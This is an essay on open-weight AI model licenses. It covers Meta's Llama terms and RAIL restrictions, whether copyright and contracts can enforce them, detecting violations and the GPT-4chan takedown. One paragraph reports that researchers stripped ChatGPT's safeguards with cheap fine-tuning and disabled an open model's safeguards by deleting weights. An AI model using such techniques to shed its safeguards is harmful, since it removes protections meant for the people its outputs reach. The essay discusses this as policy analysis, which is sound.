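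Meta's reasons for publishing weights are partly public-spirited and partly commercial. In a July 2024 essay quoted by the website Intelligibberish, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that open source AI was the "best shot" at spreading the technology's economic benefits and security. He also wrote that Meta, unlike its closed rivals, doesn't depend on selling access to models. Fortune noted in August 2026 that the Llama family gave Meta influence over what other developers built, even as its rivals earned more by selling access.

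### Which terms Kilcher's objections reach

Commercial motives also explain many of the restrictions. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg said that Meta wanted a share of the revenue when the largest cloud companies resold its models. The 700 million threshold was a crude way to make them negotiate, since it also caught social networks with no plans to resell the models. The Muse Model License targets hosting companies directly, including far smaller ones. The branding rules and the old ban on training other models also protect Meta's business. The use policy is the part meant to prevent harm, while the exclusion of Europeans mostly protects Meta from regulators.

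Kilcher's recorded objections are to licenses that forbid bad uses, so they apply most directly to the use policy and the bans in the Muse Model License. Like Attachment A of OpenRAIL-M, these restrictions can also forbid beneficial uses. A water company that used Muse Spark Open to find faults in its pumps might make the supply safer and still violate the ban on use in critical infrastructure.

Freedom 0, the standard Kilcher pointed viewers to, also rules out the ban on training other models in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses. Training a model is a purpose like any other, whatever Meta's motive for forbidding it. The branding rules only require people to give credit and let them use the model as they wish. The user threshold denies a few companies the license altogether, regardless of how they would use the model. Someone could share all of Kilcher's recorded objections to RAIL and still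 accept that Meta should charge a company like Google for a license.

### The licenses of other developers

Programmers who had alternatives began to see Meta's license terms as a drawback. Willison (2025), who writes a blog on language models, called the Llama license "janky" and a growing liability because Google's Gemma 3 and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen could now compete with Llama. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed the switch to Apache 2.0 as an improvement.

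Several of these competitors had used restrictive licenses before switching to permissive ones. DeepSeek's earlier license borrowed its structure and much of its list of forbidden uses from OpenRAIL-M, but the company released its R1 model under the MIT license in January 2025. Alibaba had required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to get a separate agreement for its largest Qwen 2.5 model, but released the open-weight Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0. Google's terms for the first Gemma models, in February 2024, repeated the duty to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, more than a year after Kilcher had criticized it. Google later released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. OpenAI chose the same license in August 2025 for gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

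These are the choices of a few large developers, and others have chosen opposite or intermediate terms. Tencent's license for its Hunyuan models has a threshold of 100 million monthly users and excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified MIT license, which requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. This condition protects Moonshot's brand and forbids no use, so it is much closer to Meta's labeling requirement than to a RAIL.

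Meta's return to restrictions with Muse Spark Open will test whether developers care as much about terms as Willison does. Riley reports that in Meta's published benchmark results, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 scored 85 on a coding test and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, also behind the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8. Muse Spark Open beat every rival on Meta's list in a test of how well models use outside software tools, which gives developers whose applications depend on such tools a reason to put up with its license.

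## Whether a license can prevent misuse

A license that forbids harassment does not technically stop a harasser who has downloaded the model from using it. The license prevents misuse only if users obey it or someone can make them. Critics of use restrictions claim that bad actors ignore licenses, that honest users bear the burden of complying, and that the licenses may lack legal force even against a violator whom the developer has identified. Each of these claims could be true without the others.

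### Kilcher's position on misuse

Kilcher's word "counterproductive" implies some version of the claim about honest users, because a license that merely failed to stop misuse would be useless but harmless. The claim about legal force is probably the subject of "This has nothing to do with copyright", a chapter in his 2022 video. Kilcher gives no argument for it in his notes, but he links to four pages on the subject: Wikipedia's entries on copyright and creative works, a law firm's report that the US Copyright Office had again refused to protect works made by AI, and an article in a New York University law journal. His argument is probably that copyright protects human creativity, and an algorithm produces the weights, so there is no copyright in the weights to license.

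Kilcher discussed control of AI models with Jon Krohn in the Super Data Science Podcast's *OpenAssistant* (2023). Krohn described people who prefer proprietary models because the owners can control who uses them. Kilcher called this a strange idea and replied that "the proprietary will be able to control the rest". He accused companies like OpenAI of seeking regulation so that nobody could catch up with them. His distrust could extend to use restrictions, which also give developers power over other people, but he didn't discuss them in the interview. He mentioned a license only to explain that OpenAssistant had to copy Llama's terms for its Llama-based models.

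Kilcher also urged independent developers to use published weights in ways a large company would never think of. OpenAI had released the weights of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, but not those of its image generator DALL·E, so hobbyists used CLIP to steer other image models. Someone else used Stable Diffusion to turn words for a mood into a color palette. License drafters can't weigh the value of uses nobody has invented yet, which is a reason to keep lists of forbidden uses short. But OpenRAIL-M would have allowed both of these uses, so they are better evidence for publishing weights than against restricting their use.

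Kilcher isn't documented as arguing that bad actors ignore licenses, though many critics of RAIL do. The claim would fit the video's chapter on bad uses of open source software, but neither the notes nor the interview contains it.

### Copyright in model weights

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, conclude in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that US copyright law probably doesn't protect most model weights.

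1. Copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office explained that a person must have had "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its creative elements. It compared a prompt for an AI system to instructions for a commissioned artist, which don't make the client the author of the picture.
2. Training begins with random numbers, which an algorithm adjusts until the model makes better predictions. Developers choose the data and the training method, but nobody at BigScience chose the value of any of BLOOM's weights. The developers' position resembles that of the artist's client.
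3. Copyright doesn't cover procedures, systems or methods of operation, however someone writes them down. Weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output, so a court could deny them protection even if it found a human author.

A developer could answer that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though most people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of a program that a person wrote, while weights have no human-written original.

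The developer could instead claim copyright in the selection of the training data. Copyright can protect a creative selection, but taking nearly everything on the internet isn't one, and a model is rarely similar enough to its dataset to count as an adaptation of it. The argument would also be risky for the developer, because artists and publishers who sue AI companies often allege that models contain their works, and the developer's claim could support that allegation. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but users can replace that software.

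No court had ruled on the status of weights when Henderson and Lemley wrote, and other countries may treat them differently. European Union law, for example, separately protects some databases that took a large investment to build, whereas the United States has no such right.

If weights have no copyright, paragraph 2 of OpenRAIL-M grants permission to do things that nobody needed permission for. A user who breaks the license's rules can't lose the right to do those things, because that right didn't come from the license. The same weakness affects every license for weights, including copyleft licenses, Apache 2.0 and Kilcher's own OpenRAIL++. It matters less for permissive licenses, which require little beyond notices, than for licenses meant to control users.

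Even if courts did recognize copyright in weights, a licensor could sue for infringement only over terms tied to the rights that copyright grants, such as copying and adaptation. Breaking any other term would only be a breach of contract. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a US appeals court held that World of Warcraft players who used forbidden bots had broken their agreement with the publisher but had not infringed its copyright. A court could treat a model license's ban on medical advice the same way. Stallman's doubt about whether copyright can support use restrictions therefore has some basis in case law.

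### Contracts and later recipients

Even if model weights have no copyright, a developer may have a contract claim against someone who breaks terms they accepted. Meta and Stability AI now make people accept their terms before downloading models from the official pages, and US courts generally enforce such agreements.

A license is harder to enforce once someone shares the model file. Suppose a student accepts Meta's terms, downloads Llama and uploads a copy elsewhere without the license. A stranger downloads the copy and uses it to write fraudulent emails. Meta might sue the student for leaving out the terms, but the stranger never agreed to them, and a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who made it. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with altered or missing licenses. They also found that one of Stability AI's own demonstration pages for Stable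 Diffusion didn't link to any terms.

OpenRAIL-M tries to close this gap by requiring anyone who shares the model to pass on the restrictions. If the student had passed them on, the stranger might have a contract with the student, who has little reason to sue. The original developer would have to show that it can enforce an agreement between two other people. Mitchell compares this to a lawsuit by the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that bought televisions made by Vizio and demanded the source code due under the GPL. The Conservancy argued that the GPL was meant to benefit buyers like itself. If courts apply the same reasoning to model licenses, BigScience or perhaps a victim of harassment could sue under a contract that neither had signed.

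US copyright law also overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, and contract law is state law. Courts disagree about how far this goes:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, so people can enforce it.
- In 2022 the appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court found that it was trying to control copying through a contract.
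- In 2024 a federal judge in California rejected claims by the social network X against a company that had collected its users' public posts. The judge wrote that X was trying to create a "private copyright system".

Under the stricter decisions, Llama 2's ban on using its output to train other models would be among the first terms to become unenforceable, because it controls copying and protects Meta from competition. A ban on impersonating people is more likely to be enforceable, because it concerns the purpose of the use and protects privacy. Henderson and Lemley think some narrow restrictions of this kind could survive. The argument that RAIL licenses are unenforceable is therefore weaker under contract law than under copyright law, at least where the violator personally accepted a specific ban.

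Laws against hacking do little to help a license prevent misuse. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that people with lawful access to a computer system don't violate the main federal hacking statute just by using it for a forbidden purpose. Henderson and Lemley conclude that removing a safety filter from lawfully downloaded weights isn't hacking either.

A developer that won a contract case might still get very little in damages. The victim of a fake intimate image suffers serious harm, but the developer would struggle to put a figure on its own loss. Many developers also have a reason not to sue. They trained their models on data from websites, some of which forbid this in their terms, and a strong precedent for enforcing terms of use could help those websites sue them.

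When their article appeared in 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms of use. They considered Stable Diffusion an ideal test case, since people had widely used it to make sexual images of others without consent, which its licenses would forbid. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that had adapted open models to make such images. The suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices, not on a model license. This supports Perens's view that licenses can leave crimes to public law, although a suit based on the license might also have succeeded.

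### Detecting violations

A developer also has to find out about a violation before it can act. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, support use restrictions but found the means of checking compliance "severely lacking". Their own data concern which licenses people choose, and come from a public website they ran that builds a license from ten compulsory use restrictions and up to fifteen optional ones. Between March 2024 and May 2025 people created 308 licenses with it, not counting obvious tests. About half the users customized the list, most often by adding bans on deceiving others (25% of licenses), defaming or harassing people (24%) and breaking the law (23%).

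They also examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a license. RAIL licenses accounted for 12.1% and open source licenses for 61.5%, apparently as shares of the licensed models. That would put about 79,000 models under RAIL licenses, roughly twice the approximately 40,000 repositories that McDuff and colleagues counted at the end of 2023 in their earlier study. RAIL's share, however, had fallen by about half from 24% in January 2024. The two studies may have classified licenses differently, so both comparisons are uncertain.

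None of these numbers measures whether anyone obeys the restrictions. Software that scans code can find a copy of a licensed program, but it can't detect what the user does with the program. McDuff and colleagues suggest public complaint forums, hidden "fingerprints" that identify a model, and watermarks in its output. A fingerprint could help developers prove that a company's chatbot contains their model, but it would be of little use against someone who runs the model at home to write fraudulent emails, which can look exactly like honest ones.

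One well-known violation became public because the people responsible had published their work. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama model to build a military tool called ChatBIT. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorized and broke its acceptable use policy. It also dismissed a single outdated model as unimportant.

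The policy let Meta disown the project, which is useful to a company under political pressure. But Meta had no account to close and could not take the weights back. If it had sued a military institute in China, the state's own courts would have decided the case. Stallman described the same obstacle to suing a government that tortures. The episode is good evidence that a determined state can ignore a license, but weaker evidence about ordinary companies, which have more to fear from a lawsuit.

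### What restrictions can still achieve

Companies may obey a license term they could probably defeat in court, because a lawsuit would be expensive. Henderson and Lemley have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, and they cite research by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel bound by contracts even when courts wouldn't enforce them. AI researchers also take license terms seriously. According to one news report, a prominent researcher left Google because it had trained a model on ChatGPT output, despite OpenAI's rule against building competing models.

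This partly supports Muñoz Ferrandis's hope that restrictions will become social norms. However, the rule in the Google case protected OpenAI's business, not public safety. The habit of respecting licenses can serve either purpose, but developers have a stronger financial motive to enforce terms that protect their income.

Standard wording can make restrictions less harmful to honest users. The license website's compulsory medical clause allows a model to give medical advice under professional oversight if the system meets any certification or safety standard the law requires. The clinic that wanted a doctor to check its explanations of blood tests would have a way to comply, which OpenRAIL-M doesn't offer. The charity translating a refugee's testimony would be no better off, because the ban on use in asylum processes is also compulsory.

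A license can also support a request to remove copies of a model. After the LLaMA leak, Meta sent US copyright takedown notices to websites, but it gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices. Such notices depend on copyright, and it is uncertain whether copyright covers model weights. A website can still choose to remove a model because its uploader ignored the license.

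Developers can forbid some things that the US government can't. The Constitution protects much hateful speech and disinformation from legal bans, but a private contract may restrict them. Henderson and Lemley see this as an advantage of use restrictions, but they also worry about leaving such decisions to a few companies, because licenses, unlike laws, don't go through a political process.

### Licenses as a public assurance

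Developers have cited their licenses to the US government as a safeguard. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked whether open models could reduce equity in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. In response, Meta pointed to the uses its Llama 2 policy prohibits. Stability AI described how it filtered training data and tested its models, and added that its most capable models had "acceptable use licenses" against various unlawful or misleading applications. The agency later discussed a system in which officials would review and approve model licenses before release.

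The technical measures on Stability AI's list also have weaknesses. Henderson and Lemley cite experiments in which researchers removed ChatGPT's safeguards with additional training that cost less than a dollar, and disabled an open model's safeguards by deleting 3% of its weights. A license is most needed when such measures fail, but even then it works only if the developer detects the misuse and acts. An official who counted the license as a separate layer of protection would overestimate the model's safety.

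California has gone further by requiring certain license terms by law. Its AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to mark AI-generated content with hidden labels and to make licensees agree by contract to keep the labeling function. A developer that learns of a violation must revoke the license within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will have much effect on open-weight models, since the license may be unenforceable. But the Act also requires the licensee to stop using the system after revocation. Because this duty is statutory, it doesn't depend on whether copyright protects the weights, although someone still has to discover the violation.

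### Costs for honest users

Use restrictions can burden the wrong people, and safety researchers are the clearest example. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users to circumvent the model's safety measures and makes no exception for research. A university team that removed those measures to test how easily a criminal could do so would violate the policy. Like a hospital facing OpenRAIL-M's medical ban, the team is more likely than a criminal to obey. Researchers have complained that such terms discourage safety work and have asked for legal protection for good-faith testing.

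Llama 3.2's rule is better support for Kilcher's description of use restrictions as counterproductive than the general claim that criminals ignore rules. Criminals also ignore laws against fraud, but those laws are still worth having because the police can enforce them and honest people lose nothing by obeying. The police can't enforce Llama 3.2's rule, and honest people do lose something by obeying it. The police can't enforce a model license's ban on fraud either, but honest people lose nothing by obeying it, so the ban is closer to useless than to harmful.

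### GPT-4chan and control by a platform

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can enforce its rules without a court. In January 2024 OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president, because the chatbot broke OpenAI's usage policies. For an open-weight model, the nearest equivalent is for the website that hosts the file to restrict access to it.

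Kilcher released GPT-4chan in June 2022, a few months before his license video. He had trained the model on posts from the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan and let bots running it post thousands of messages there. Many AI researchers condemned the project, and Hugging Face, which hosted the weights, blocked further downloads.

Hugging Face could block the model without proving that anyone owned the weights or had agreed to a contract. It couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded, and the model continued to circulate on other sites. But the block slowed its spread and made it harder for casual users to find, which is more than a license could have done against people who had never agreed to it.

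A use restriction would have been especially ineffective here because Kilcher was the licensor. His critics objected to his own experiment as well as to what others might do with the model, and his license would not have restricted his own use. A platform can check developers more effectively because it can overrule them, but this also gives it power over what everyone else may download. Hugging Face's block was also less precise than a license because it shut out people who wanted to study the model along with those who wanted to harass others.
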